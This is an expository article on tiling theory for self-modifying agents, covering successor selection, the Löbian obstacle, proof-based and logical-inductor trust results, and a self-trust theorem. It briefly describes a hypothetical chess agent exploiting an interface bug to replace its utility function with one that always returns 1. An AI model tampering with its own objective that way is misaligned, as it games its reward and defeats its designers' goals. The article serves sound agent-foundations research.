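# Self-modification and successor-building in expected-utility agents that sometimes act at random

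## Agents that choose their own successors

In the theory of rational agents, self-modification means that an agent's available actions include changes to the agent itself. A simple example is a program that can edit its own source code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives two more examples: a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Building a second machine and handing the work over to it also counts as self-modification. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. The future self of such an agent is part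 of its environment, and the agent's present actions can change it.

The theory is about which features of an agent persist when it can choose its own successor. Most of it concerns agents that maximize expected utility. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the theory's results on goal preservation are conditional and apply to idealized agents. Agents that learn commonly take some actions at random to find out what those actions do, and when such an agent can also rewrite itself, it is not obvious that its goal will stay unchanged.

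### A chain of programs

A forum post of 2018, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, has the simplest model. A program takes no input, runs, and outputs a pair: an action, and another program. At the next step that other program runs and outputs a pair of its own. With πₙ for the program in charge at step n, and aₙ for its action, the process looks like this:

π₁ → (a₁, π₂), π₂ → (a₂, π₃), π₃ → (a₃, π₄), …

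The program that an agent chooses to run at the next step is its *successor*. The first program, π₁, determines the whole infinite chain of successors and therefore the whole sequence of actions, or the probability of each sequence if some programs act at random. π₂ can be the same program as π₁, and a program that always chooses itself is an ordinary agent that never modifies itself.

Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the entire sequence of actions, U(a₁, a₂, a₃, …). At step n, the agent compares pairs (x, π), where x is an action and π is a candidate successor. A pair's value is the utility of the sequence consisting of the n − 1 past actions, then x, then all the actions taken by the chain of successors starting with π. Changing programs therefore affects utility only through the actions that the new chain takes.

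Everitt and colleagues work with a fuller version, in which the environment answers each action with an observation. A *policy* is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action, and each action also selects the policy for the next step. Their agents select policies by name because a policy's outputs include choices of policy, and if every policy could be an output, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name, and no agent can select them. An agent that merely learns does not modify itself in this sense, because it follows one policy throughout, and that policy already specifies a response to each possible history.

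The agent rarely knows a pair's utility, so it uses *expected utility*, which the textbook chapter in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines as the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *conditional expectation*, written E[U | x], is the same average calculated with the probabilities the agent assigns supposing x is true. The *argmax* of a function is the set of inputs that give its largest value. An *expected-utility maximizer*, or argmax agent, scores every pair on its menu by expected utility and outputs one from the argmax, using some rule to break ties.

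An *exploration step* is a step at which the agent draws its action at random instead of taking the best one. The *exploration rate* ε_t is the probability that step t is an exploration step. In the chain model, the agent outputs a pair, an action and a successor, so the definition of an exploration step can be read in two ways. The random draw may cover only the action, while the agent still chooses the best successor, or it may cover the pair, in which case the agent sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen program.

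### Two buttons and a menu

An agent presses a green or a red button at each step. Pressing green at step n is worth 1/2ⁿ and pressing red is worth nothing, so a chain of agents that always presses green gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The agent maximizes expected utility, but at each step it explores with probability 0.1. When it explores, it picks the button by flipping a fair coin, so it presses red by accident one time in twenty. Exploration randomizes only the button, not the choice of successor. The agent can choose among four successors, and the last column gives the expected utility of pressing green now and then handing over to each one.

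| Successor | Utility function | Decision rule | Explores? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | green | argmax | yes | 0.975 |
| Non-explorer | green | argmax | no | 1 |
| Red-seeker | red | argmax | no | 0.5 |
| Green-presser | none | always press green | no | 1 |

The figure for the copy, 1/2 for the present press plus 0.95 of the remaining 1/2, assumes that it and every later copy will choose another copy as successor. The first copy might instead hand over to the non-explorer after one step, which would make the sum 1/2 + 0.95 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.9875. To score a successor correctly, the agent has to know which successors that program would choose, which ones those would choose, and so on.

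The table also separates three features that people often conflate when they speak of an agent "staying the same": its utility function, its decision rule, and its habit of exploring. The non-explorer keeps the first two but stops exploring. The red-seeker keeps the decision rule but not the utility function. The green-presser has no utility function and doesn't weigh options, yet it does perfectly well by the original agent's utility function. Behaviour alone does not always distinguish these successors, so one may have to look at their programs. Everitt and colleagues observe that, where self-modification is impossible, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that assigns maximum utility to following that policy.

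Researchers call this kind of persistence *tiling*, after tiles that repeat across a plane. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define it in terms of trust. An agent at one moment trusts an agent at a later moment if it would not prefer to modify the later agent when given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if earlier agents trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. For successors, this means that a property tiles if agents that have it never strictly prefer a successor without it, though they may be indifferent. For example, the non-explorer and the green-presser both score 1, so a non-exploring maximizer is indifferent between staying as it is and turning itself into a green-presser. Demski and colleagues also caution that trust is always relative to a particular range of possible modifications, and that a property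 seldom tiles by itself, because the argument that it persists depends on other features of the agent, which must then persist too.

Many decision rules don't appear to tile. Demski and Garrabrant mention quantilization as a guard against optimizing too hard. An agent using this rule picks at random from the top fraction (say, the best 1%) of some trusted range of actions, and it has no special reason to build the rule into its successors.

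### Why a goal might persist

An expected-utility maximizer keeps its goal, according to a simple argument that Everitt and colleagues trace to Omohundro (2008). The agent chooses a successor by its *present* utility function. A successor with a different goal will do less for the present one, so the agent will not choose it. This is why the red-seeker in the table loses.

The argument depends on the agent judging changes by its present utility function, and Everitt and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that scores each future moment by the utility function it will hold at that moment makes the replacement, because doing so guarantees the maximum score. An agent that does not realize that modifications change its later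 behaviour is indifferent to them, and may damage itself by accident. An agent that foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function leaves the bug alone, because its altered successor would play worse chess. The paper calls this last kind of agent realistic, and proves that if its initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function along the history that actually unfolds.

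The theorem assumes that the agent's first policy is already optimal, given everything that would follow from it, and that the agent knows what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". These assumptions are harmless in a case with two buttons and four short programs, but they become doubtful when the successor is worth having because it can work out things that the present agent cannot.

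In a variant of this example, green pays at step n if the nth in a list of long computations comes out even, and red pays if it comes out odd. The agent cannot finish these computations in time, but a candidate successor can. If the agent could list the successor's presses in advance, it would already know the answers and would not need the successor. But it may still have excellent reason to believe that the successor will press whichever button pays.

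The *Vingean principle* holds that an agent must reason about a more capable successor in abstract terms, since an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would be as capable itself. Demski and colleagues credit it to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013). Fallenstein and Soares later argued in *Vingean Reflection* that formal models of self-improvement should respect it. The usual framework of expected utility maximization does not, according to their abstract in *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper. Demski and Garrabrant attribute this to the assumption in standard Bayesian decision theory that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing one particular optimal policy in advance. People plan in less detail. A driver going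 to an unfamiliar city, for example, plans the route beforehand and leaves the individual steps to her later self.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Kasparov. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play at least as well by copying them, so its programmers had to do without that knowledge. They understood how it searched, and this justified their belief that it was trying to win. A reader objects below the entry that one could predict every move by running Deep Blue's code by hand on paper. This is true, but it would take an unfeasible amount of time, and the principle only has force when time or computing power is limited. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* states the formal version of the principle as a syntactic rule that a successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers.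 The agent may rely on "every action the successor takes will meet this standard", but not on "the successor will press green at step 17".

Either proof or probability can support a statement of the permitted kind. Proof faces the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent proof-based agent cannot in general prove that everything an equally strong successor proves is true. Using probability instead requires an unusual kind of probability.

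### Probabilities for things one could in principle work out

The output of a known program is a logical fact, which can be settled by enough computation without observing the outside world. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such facts, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every provable statement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) allows it by treating each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities are prices, so a probability of 50% means that it will buy or sell the share at 50 cents. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that revises its prices each day so that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk tolerance can make unlimited profit from them. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion and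 derive many properties from the criterion. For instance, if late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor comes to give about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7, and it revises the figure if it later computes the digit. It can also hold probabilities about its own future probabilities, which an agent needs in order to judge its own successors. These guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to set in, and an agent would still need a rule for turning a logical inductor's beliefs into choices.

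### Two ways to weigh an action

*Evidential* evaluation scores an action by the conditional expectation of utility given that the agent takes it. If S₁, S₂, … are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains, then *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the value of an act A as the sum of U(A and Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ | A) over all the states. The agent thus treats each act as a piece of news and prefers the one that would be the best news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the standard test case, in which two players who think exactly alike, and know it, must each decide in isolation whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a player believes that the other player matches her choice nine times in ten, cooperation has an evidential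 value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defection has 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so she cooperates.

*Causal* evaluation judges an act by what it would bring about. It replaces P(Sᵢ | A) with a probability that tracks the act's influence on the state, and a player in a separate room has no influence on her twin. Let p be the chance that the twin cooperates, which is the same whatever she does. Cooperation then has expected utility 3p, and defection has 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is larger for every p. She defects, because her cooperation would be evidence that her twin cooperates but would not cause it. The disagreement between the two methods matters for an agent that picks successors, since its successors are programs that may think very much as it does.

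*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* uses an evidential agent, which conditions on "I take this action". The formula is defined only for actions with positive probability. An agent that has already worked out that it will press green gives probability 0 to pressing red, so its estimate for red becomes 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. Exploration steps fix this if the agent cannot tell when one is coming. They also make the agent do worse, as the copy's score in the table shows, and Everitt and colleagues remark that realistic agents may therefore modify themselves to stop exploring. An agent that changed only this would keep its utility function and still maximize it. But the argument for goal preservation requires every program in the chain to pick the best pair it can find, and an agent that explores does not always do that. If each program in the chain acts at random with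 probability ε_t, does the chain keep its goal?

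## Accepting a successor by proof

The oldest tiling results concern an agent that does nothing at random and doesn't estimate anything either: it acts only on proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in 2013. The agent reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. (The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA.) Let G be the sentence "the goal is achieved", and let T ⊢ P mean that T proves P. The agent's rule is

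take action b only if T ⊢ (b → G).

Building a successor is an action like any other, so the same rule applies to it. The agent cannot approve a candidate B that has the same goal, theory and rule as the agent, even though this ought to be the easiest case.

### Why the agent rejects its own copy

To reason about B's proofs, the agent needs sentences of T that are about provability in T. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so arithmetic can encode them as numbers. The sentence □P is shorthand for the arithmetical claim that T contains a proof of P. One might expect T to prove □P → P for every P, since this only means that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem shows otherwise:

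if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

T can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T has no proof of P. It also proves that if T has no proof of P, adding "P is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Because adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves P.

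Now let P be a plain contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. If T proved □⊥ → ⊥, it would prove ⊥. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are correct, which is what the agent needs when it considers B:

1. The agent reads B's code and proves that B takes an action b only if □(b → G).
2. To approve B, the agent has to prove that whatever B does will achieve the goal. For each action b that B might take, it needs b → G itself.
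3. The step from one to the other is □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions b for which it already proves b → G.

An agent that could prove in advance that each of B's possible actions is safe would get past the last step. But by the Vingean principle, the agent cannot work out beforehand what a successor worth building will do. The result is odd because B may be perfectly safe, and anyone who believes T's axioms has every reason to believe B's proofs. The agent acts on proofs in T, but it can't derive in T that such proofs are reliable when B uses them. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the Löbian obstacle as the inability to form this kind of trust.

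A real program can only search through proofs up to some maximum length, but this limit does not easily remove the difficulty, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem that applies to reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

### Weaker and weaker theories

Löb's theorem still allows a theory to prove that a *weaker* theory is reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use this to build a sequence of theories that starts with a theory T₀. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P, T₂ is T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ includes the axiom "if T₄ proves P, then P" for every P. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃.

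After five handovers the chain reaches T₀, and the program in charge can no longer approve a successor that relies on proofs in T₀. An agent that expected to rewrite itself once a day for ten years would have to start about 3,650 levels above T₀. Even then it could never approve an exact copy of itself, and each successor would be able to prove less than its maker, which is the opposite of what a theory of self-improvement needs.

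### Chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, presents a toy problem in which it is possible to do better. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y, whose source code it is shown, as its successor. X is a *winner* if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on without end. Otherwise X is a *loser*. To keep uncertainty about computation out of the problem, X may consult an oracle that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence.

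It's easy to write a winner. X can take the chocolate and refuse every successor, or accept only programs with source code identical to its own. The first policy rules out all self-modification, and the second would reject a copy with one harmless change. X could instead accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner, but then the Löbian obstacle makes X reject itself.

One repair is to have X accept Y if PA proves the sentence P, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, since P is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every loser. By definition, a winner accepts only winners, so if X accepts Y, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, and □P amounts to "X accepts Y", so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P whatever program Y is, including one that always turns chocolate down.

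The rule that works counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. More precisely, PA must prove the following:

for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't lose within n steps.

X is a winner under this rule. It can't lose in one step, because it always takes the chocolate. Suppose it can't lose within n steps, and let Y be any program that it accepts. PA has proved the sentence above about Y, and PA proves only true sentences, so Y can't lose within n steps either. X could lose within n + 1 steps only by refusing the chocolate or by accepting a program that loses within n steps, and it does neither. By induction, X can't lose within any finite number of steps. Every loser loses after some finite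 number of steps, so X is not a loser.

X also accepts itself, because the required sentence for Y = X has the form "if A, then A". It accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, and many modified versions of itself. Suppose that Y takes the chocolate but would accept some program Z that refuses it. Y loses in two steps and X never loses, so the required sentence is false for n = 2, and PA does not prove it.

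The argument that defeated the earlier rule fails here because the bounds differ by one step. "X accepts Y" implies that if X can't lose within n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose within n. The rule requires a stronger claim, with the same n on both sides. PA therefore doesn't prove □P → P from the definition alone, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The proof that X wins assumes that PA proves only true things, which X cannot prove in PA. Someone outside the chain who trusts PA can therefore know that X is a winner, while X accepts its copy without having proved that either of them is one. X checks only that a handover does not bring the chain closer to losing. In a comment, cousin_it passes on another rule, from a reader called Wei, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always takes chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. This rule also makes self-acceptance trivial, but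 the two rules differ, because cousin_it found a program that passes the step-counting test and fails Wei's.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor returned to the chocolate problem in May 2025, in *Working through a small tiling result*. He calls a program *good* if, in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate. His first bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. For this bot to accept itself, T would have to prove that

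for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. Then good(Y) is plainly false, and the sentence reduces to □⊥ → ⊥, which no consistent theory proves.

Payor's remedy is to change what the bot looks for. In the new sense, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. The new bot accepts Y if T proves that Y is good in the new sense. To accept itself, it now needs

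for every Y, □good_new(Y) → □good_new(Y),

which is trivial. The bot no longer has to show in advance that all future proofs are correct. It has to show only that whenever it accepts a successor, there will be a proof about that successor. Someone who trusts T can then walk down any finite chain and convert each proof into a fact, until the whole chain turns out to be good in the original sense.

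The new bot accepts everything the old one did, as well as the old bot itself. A reader objected that a self-referential definition might have many solutions, in which case the bot would trust its copies but not a variant built on a different solution. The reader later withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

But the bot rejects some successors that it seemingly should accept. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y if it finds a proof that *a proof exists* that Y is good. To approve this program, the bot would have to infer "there is a proof" from "there is a proof that there is a proof", which again requires T to trust itself. Payor calls the method brittle and says the idea was at least thirteen years old. He thinks the adjustment he made by hand should follow from a better theory of how a reasoner can trust its own proofs.

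### Beating a fallback

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extends the proof-based approach from the chocolate problem, where a program either wins or loses, to expected-utility maximizers, which have to compare amounts of expected utility. The setting is a causal graph, a network of variables in which arrows show what influences what. The agent is one of the variables. It receives an observation o and sets an action a, and the action may install a program in another variable further down the graph, which then acts as the agent's child.

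The agent has two working parts. A *suggester* searches for an action together with a proof about that action, by any method whatever. A *verifier* checks the proof and carries out the action if the proof is valid. If the suggester finds nothing, the agent follows a *fallback policy*, a rule fixed in advance that assigns an action to each observation. To depart from the fallback, the agent must have a proof in its theory T that

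E[U | o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | o, do(A := fallback(o))].

The notation do(A := a) means setting the action to a and following the consequences through the graph, as causal evaluation does. This agent needs only an action that is provably no worse than the fallback, not the best action, so it isn't an argmax agent.

Suppose the action under consideration installs a child that is itself a suggester-verifier agent with the same utility function. Soares shows that the parent can prove the required inequality if T proves four things:

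- Whatever the child does, it either follows its own fallback or has a proof, in its own theory T′, that its action is at least as good as that fallback.
- The child's fallback is at least as good as the parent's.
- Whatever T′ proves about such comparisons is true.
- The action really does install the child, with probability 1.

The derivation averages over the observations the child might make. For each one, the child's action is at least as good as its fallback, so the same holds on average, and the child's fallback is at least as good as the parent's. The parent doesn't need to know what the child will do. For example, suppose a long computation decides which of the two buttons pays, and both fallbacks are "always press green". The child presses red only when it has a proof that red does at least as well. The parent can see that this never does worse than always pressing green, even though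 it can't tell which presses will be red.

The Löbian obstacle remains in the condition about T′. If T′ is the same theory as T, then T has to prove its own reliability, which a consistent T can't do. The parent can satisfy the condition by giving the child a weaker theory, but this brings back the descending ladder and its drawbacks. The result shows how far trust in a successor's proofs carries over to expected utility, but it doesn't justify that trust.

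Soares later drops the assumption that installation is certain to succeed. The parent may then install the child if the average value over success and failure exceeds the value of its own fallback. Suppose installation works nine times in ten, a failed attempt is worth 0.2, and the child's fallback is worth 0.8. The average is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. A parent whose fallback is worth 0.70 can go ahead, but one whose fallback is worth 0.75 cannot justify the installation in this way. The randomness comes from the environment, as when a cosmic ray corrupts the child's memory, and the agent is still a fixed function from observations to actions.

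### Finite chains and random errors

All these arguments involve a finite number of handovers. The ladder of theories eventually ends, Soares considers one parent and one child, and any failure in the chocolate problem appears after finitely many steps. The arguments don't cover the procrastination paradox, in which each program may leave a task to the next forever.

They also do not allow an agent to act at random. A program that refuses chocolate one time in twenty is neither a winner nor good in Payor's sense, even if it chooses well the rest of the time. A reader of Payor's post suggested relaxing the standard by letting the program at generation n fail with probability at most ε_n and requiring the product of the factors (1 − ε_n) to stay close to one. This would tolerate some errors, but only if they become rare quickly. If the failure probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, an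 endless chain has a 1/2 chance of never failing. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the first n generations all avoid failure is 1/(n + 1), which falls toward zero as n grows.

Using probabilities for the agent's beliefs, too, might avoid the Löbian obstacle. In an April 2013 forum post, *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, Stuart Armstrong examined this idea by replacing "T proves Q" with "Q has probability at least 1 − a", for some small a. The usual proof of Löb's theorem then fails, because small margins of error enter when a reasoner makes statements about its own probabilities. The discussion below the post raised the possibility that a different proof might still succeed. The reply was that Christiano and colleagues had apparently proved that a coherent probability distribution with certain properties exists, and that any such distribution must violate a probabilistic Löb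 theorem.

This removes an objection to self-trust, but it doesn't show that any agent tiles. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a forum post about the paper by Christiano and colleagues, cautioned that the obstacle would not be resolved until someone had a computable version of the theory and could show a self-modifying agent using it. Demski and colleagues also note that Armstrong gave no positive tiling result. But they study expected-utility maximizers for the reason he gave: Löb's theorem puts serious obstacles in the way of agents that must prove their actions satisfactory, and agents that reason probabilistically don't face those obstacles.

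Payor is less sure that probability is the answer. He expects that whatever works with probabilistic reasoning can also work in logic, once some missing pieces are added. He also asks why anyone should trust a given probability distribution on the questions that matter for safety. Logical inductors are the best candidate he knows of, because they come to trust their own future probabilities. But as he understands it, they guarantee only that the total distortion over an unlimited future is finite, so the probabilities could still be badly wrong when the agent picks its successor.

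## Trusting oneself a fixed number of steps ahead

A logical inductor can rely on a statement without first proving it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, a logical inductor that learns its theorems from PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, once n is large enough the inductor is nearly certain on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols.

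The restricted inductor tiling theorem concerns an agent that uses a logical inductor's expectations to choose actions and never explores. Under one substantial assumption, the agent comes to trust its own next k choices, for any fixed k, at least as much as those of any rival from a certain class.

### What a logical inductor expects of itself

Garrabrant and colleagues call a quantity such as "the utility of the actions this program will take" a *logically uncertain variable*, meaning a formula that provably defines exactly one number. Another example is the number that equals 1 if infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and 0 otherwise.

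On day n, the inductor divides the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal slices and averages its probabilities that the quantity X lies above the bottom of each slice:

Eₙ[X] = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

If the inductor assigns probability 1 to X being 0.6, this formula gives 0.75 on day 4 and 0.60 on day 100. The result stays between 0 and 1 even when the inductor assigns high probability to each of several values because it hasn't yet learned that X has only one.

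The tiling proof uses three theorems about these expectations:

- *Linearity of Expectation*: if the inductor's theory proves that Z = aX + bY, the expectations come to satisfy the same equation. In particular, two provably equal quantities come to have the same expectation, even if nobody can compute either of them yet.
- *Expectation Provability Induction*: if a quantity is at least b in every world consistent with the theory, the inductor comes to expect at least b.
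- *Expected Future Expectations*: the inductor's expectation of X today comes to equal its expectation today of what it will expect on a given later day.

Because of the last theorem, a logical inductor won't keep estimating that these quantities are low while expecting to learn tomorrow that they are high. If it expected to raise its estimate, it would raise it now.

Each theorem is about an infinite sequence of quantities, one for each day, and guarantees that the error shrinks to zero along the sequence, but guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could ruin all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor. If an agent happened to choose its successor on day 23, the theorems would not guarantee that the probabilities it used were accurate.

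Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a more direct statement of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it gives the sentence a probability of at least 95% under that supposition, even if its current probability is low. Some sentences should be exceptions, such as "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the future probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so an inductor that supposes this should give it a probability near zero. To allow for such cases, the theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that fades in gradually around p. The tiling proof doesn't need this version of self-trust, since it only uses averages over the future self's possible beliefs.

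### Two actions and a shrinking stake

At each step the agent takes one of two actions, such as pressing a green or a red button. Utility is a computable and continuous function of the whole infinite sequence of presses. Continuous means that a long enough initial run of presses determines the utility to within any given margin. The earlier example, in which pressing green at step n is worth 1/2ⁿ, is continuous because the presses after step n can add at most 1/2ⁿ in total.

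Continuity creates a problem for a theorem about limits. At step 20, green is worth less than a millionth more than red. By then the expected utilities of any two successors are almost equal, so "the agent loses nothing in the limit by keeping its own program" would be true of nearly every program. The theorem therefore uses a rescaled utility, which compares an action with the one the agent will actually take and divides the difference by the amount still at stake:

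1/2 + (utility of this action − utility of the agent's own action) / (2 × stake).

Suppose the agent will press green at step t and its later presses are fixed. The amount at stake from step t onward is 1/2^(t−1), and pressing red loses 1/2^t. Green therefore scores 1/2 and red scores 1/4, whether t is 1 or 20.

The agent computes each button's expected rescaled utility, assuming that it will choose all later presses itself, and presses the button with the higher value. It breaks ties by a fixed rule.

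The set-up's only change to logical induction is to give the betting strategies a list of the agent's past actions. A logical inductor has no mechanism for choosing which sentences to prioritize, and there are 1,048,576 possible histories after 20 steps and about 10³⁰ after 100. The agent's actions depend on the inductor's prices and may be hard to compute, so without the list an efficient strategy might never identify the actual history and bet on its utility.

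Utility here is a function defined for every sequence of actions, so the agent evaluates its actions causally, in the sense introduced earlier. An evidential agent would instead have to condition on taking the sequence, which works badly for long sequences. If the agent presses red by accident one time in twenty, three red presses in a row have probability 0.000125. Conditional expectation divides by that probability, so an error of 0.0001 in the numerator changes the estimate by 0.8. Using such a function avoids the division, but it rules out environments in which someone predicts the agent's actions, such as the case of the two players who think alike.

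### The assumption and the theorem

Let B be a rival program that outputs a button for each step. B must be *efficiently computable*, which for Garrabrant and colleagues means that the time it takes to produce its nth output grows no faster than some polynomial in n. For a decision at step t, write

- "own" for the future in which the agent chooses every press from step t onward;
- Bʲ for the future in which B chooses the next j presses and the agent chooses all the rest;
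- Eₜ[·] for the agent's expected rescaled utility at step t;
- ≈ and ≳ for "equal" and "at least", up to an error that vanishes as t grows.

The theorem's conclusion is that Eₜ[own] ≳ Eₜ[Bᵏ] for every efficiently computable B and every fixed k.

It assumes that the agent comes to see no difference in value between "I choose from here on" and "I press this particular button, the one I in fact choose, and then choose from there on". This may sound like a triviality, and for the actual past it nearly is. If the two had different prices, a trader could buy the cheap one, sell the dear one, and profit when the agent pressed the button. (An environment that punishes whatever action it predicts is an exception.)

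But the assumption also covers pasts in which someone else chose the agent's most recent presses. The agent must value the two equally after every possible string of such presses up to a fixed length c, and the theorem then holds for k up to c. There are about 2ᶜ of these equalities, and each must set in at a rate that has an efficiently computable bound. This assumes some competence off-policy, and an agent may lack the experience to judge situations it never gets itself into. Most of the doubt about applying the theorem to a real agent comes from this assumption.

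### The induction

For one step, the assumption implies that Eₜ[own] ≈ the expected utility of pressing the agent's chosen button and carrying on. By the action rule, this is at least the expected utility of pressing the button that B would press and carrying on. Because B's output is provably that button, the second expected utility equals Eₜ[B¹] in the limit, by Linearity of Expectation. So Eₜ[own] ≳ Eₜ[B¹].

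To get from j steps to j + 1, the agent considers what it will think at step t + j, after B has made j presses:

1. By Expected Future Expectations, Eₜ[Bʲ] ≈ Eₜ[Eₜ₊ⱼ[Bʲ]]. The agent's present view of the plan equals its expectation of its later view.
2. Inside the later view, B's presses are in the past. The agent replaces the description "whatever B outputs" with the actual buttons, say red, red, green. The two descriptions provably give the same utility, and Expectation Provability Induction carries the equality out to the present expectation.
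3. The agent replaces "whatever I do next" with the particular button it will choose at step t + j. This uses the assumption about altered pasts, since B and not the agent made the last j presses.
4. By the action rule, that button is at least as good as the one B would press next. Expectation Provability Induction again carries the inequality out to the present.
5. The agent replaces the listed buttons with "whatever B outputs", which now covers j + 1 presses.
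6. By Expected Future Expectations, it returns to the present and arrives at Eₜ[Bʲ⁺¹].

This gives Eₜ[Bʲ] ≳ Eₜ[Bʲ⁺¹]. In words, if B has control for a while, the agent would rather have control back after j steps than after j + 1. Together with the one-step case, this yields

Eₜ[own] ≳ Eₜ[B¹] ≳ Eₜ[B²] ≳ … ≳ Eₜ[Bᵏ].

The moves in and out of the future view compare expectations that become equal only in the limit. For its present expectation to reflect this, the agent needs an efficiently computable bound on how quickly the gap closes. In the third move, the theorem assumes such a bound. Where B's presses are spelled out, the proof contains only a sketch of an argument that traders could make unlimited money if the gap closed too slowly.

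### Rivals the agent could run itself

The induction repeatedly replaces "whatever B outputs" with a list of buttons, which is possible only if the agent can work out B's presses beforehand. Rules such as "always press green" and "press green at prime-numbered steps" meet this condition, but most of the successors one would want to know about don't. B can't consult the logical inductor's future prices, because the agent doesn't know them yet. B also can't react to a complicated environment, because the agent would then have to simulate the environment as well.

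In the variant where a long computation determines which button gives the reward, the theorem doesn't cover a successor that can finish the computation in time. By the Vingean principle, it doesn't cover more capable successors in general either. The proof-based results, however, did let an agent reason about such successors without predicting their actions.

Although the theorem gives the agent no reason to hand over to B, it also doesn't show that the agent would accept an improved version of itself. B always gives control back after k steps, and how much this matters depends on how utility is spread over time. If green at step n is worth 1/2ⁿ, the next ten presses account for 99.9% of the remaining utility, so a ten-step handover is nearly as serious as a permanent one. If green at step n is worth 1/(n(n + 1)), which also adds up to 1, the utility remaining from step t onward is 1/t, and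 the next ten presses account for a share of 10/(t + 10). At step 1,000 that is about 1%. An agent with this utility function could trust itself over every ten-step stretch and still not have settled whether to hand over permanently.

### A future self that forgets

The agent in the theorem remembers every action it has taken. Suppose instead that it explicitly records only its last five presses and summarizes older ones as "the sort of thing I do". At step 100 it considers letting B choose the next eight presses. To evaluate the plan, it asks what it would think at step 108. By then it would remember only the presses from steps 103 to 107, and it would assume that it had chosen the presses at steps 100 to 102 itself, although B had chosen them.

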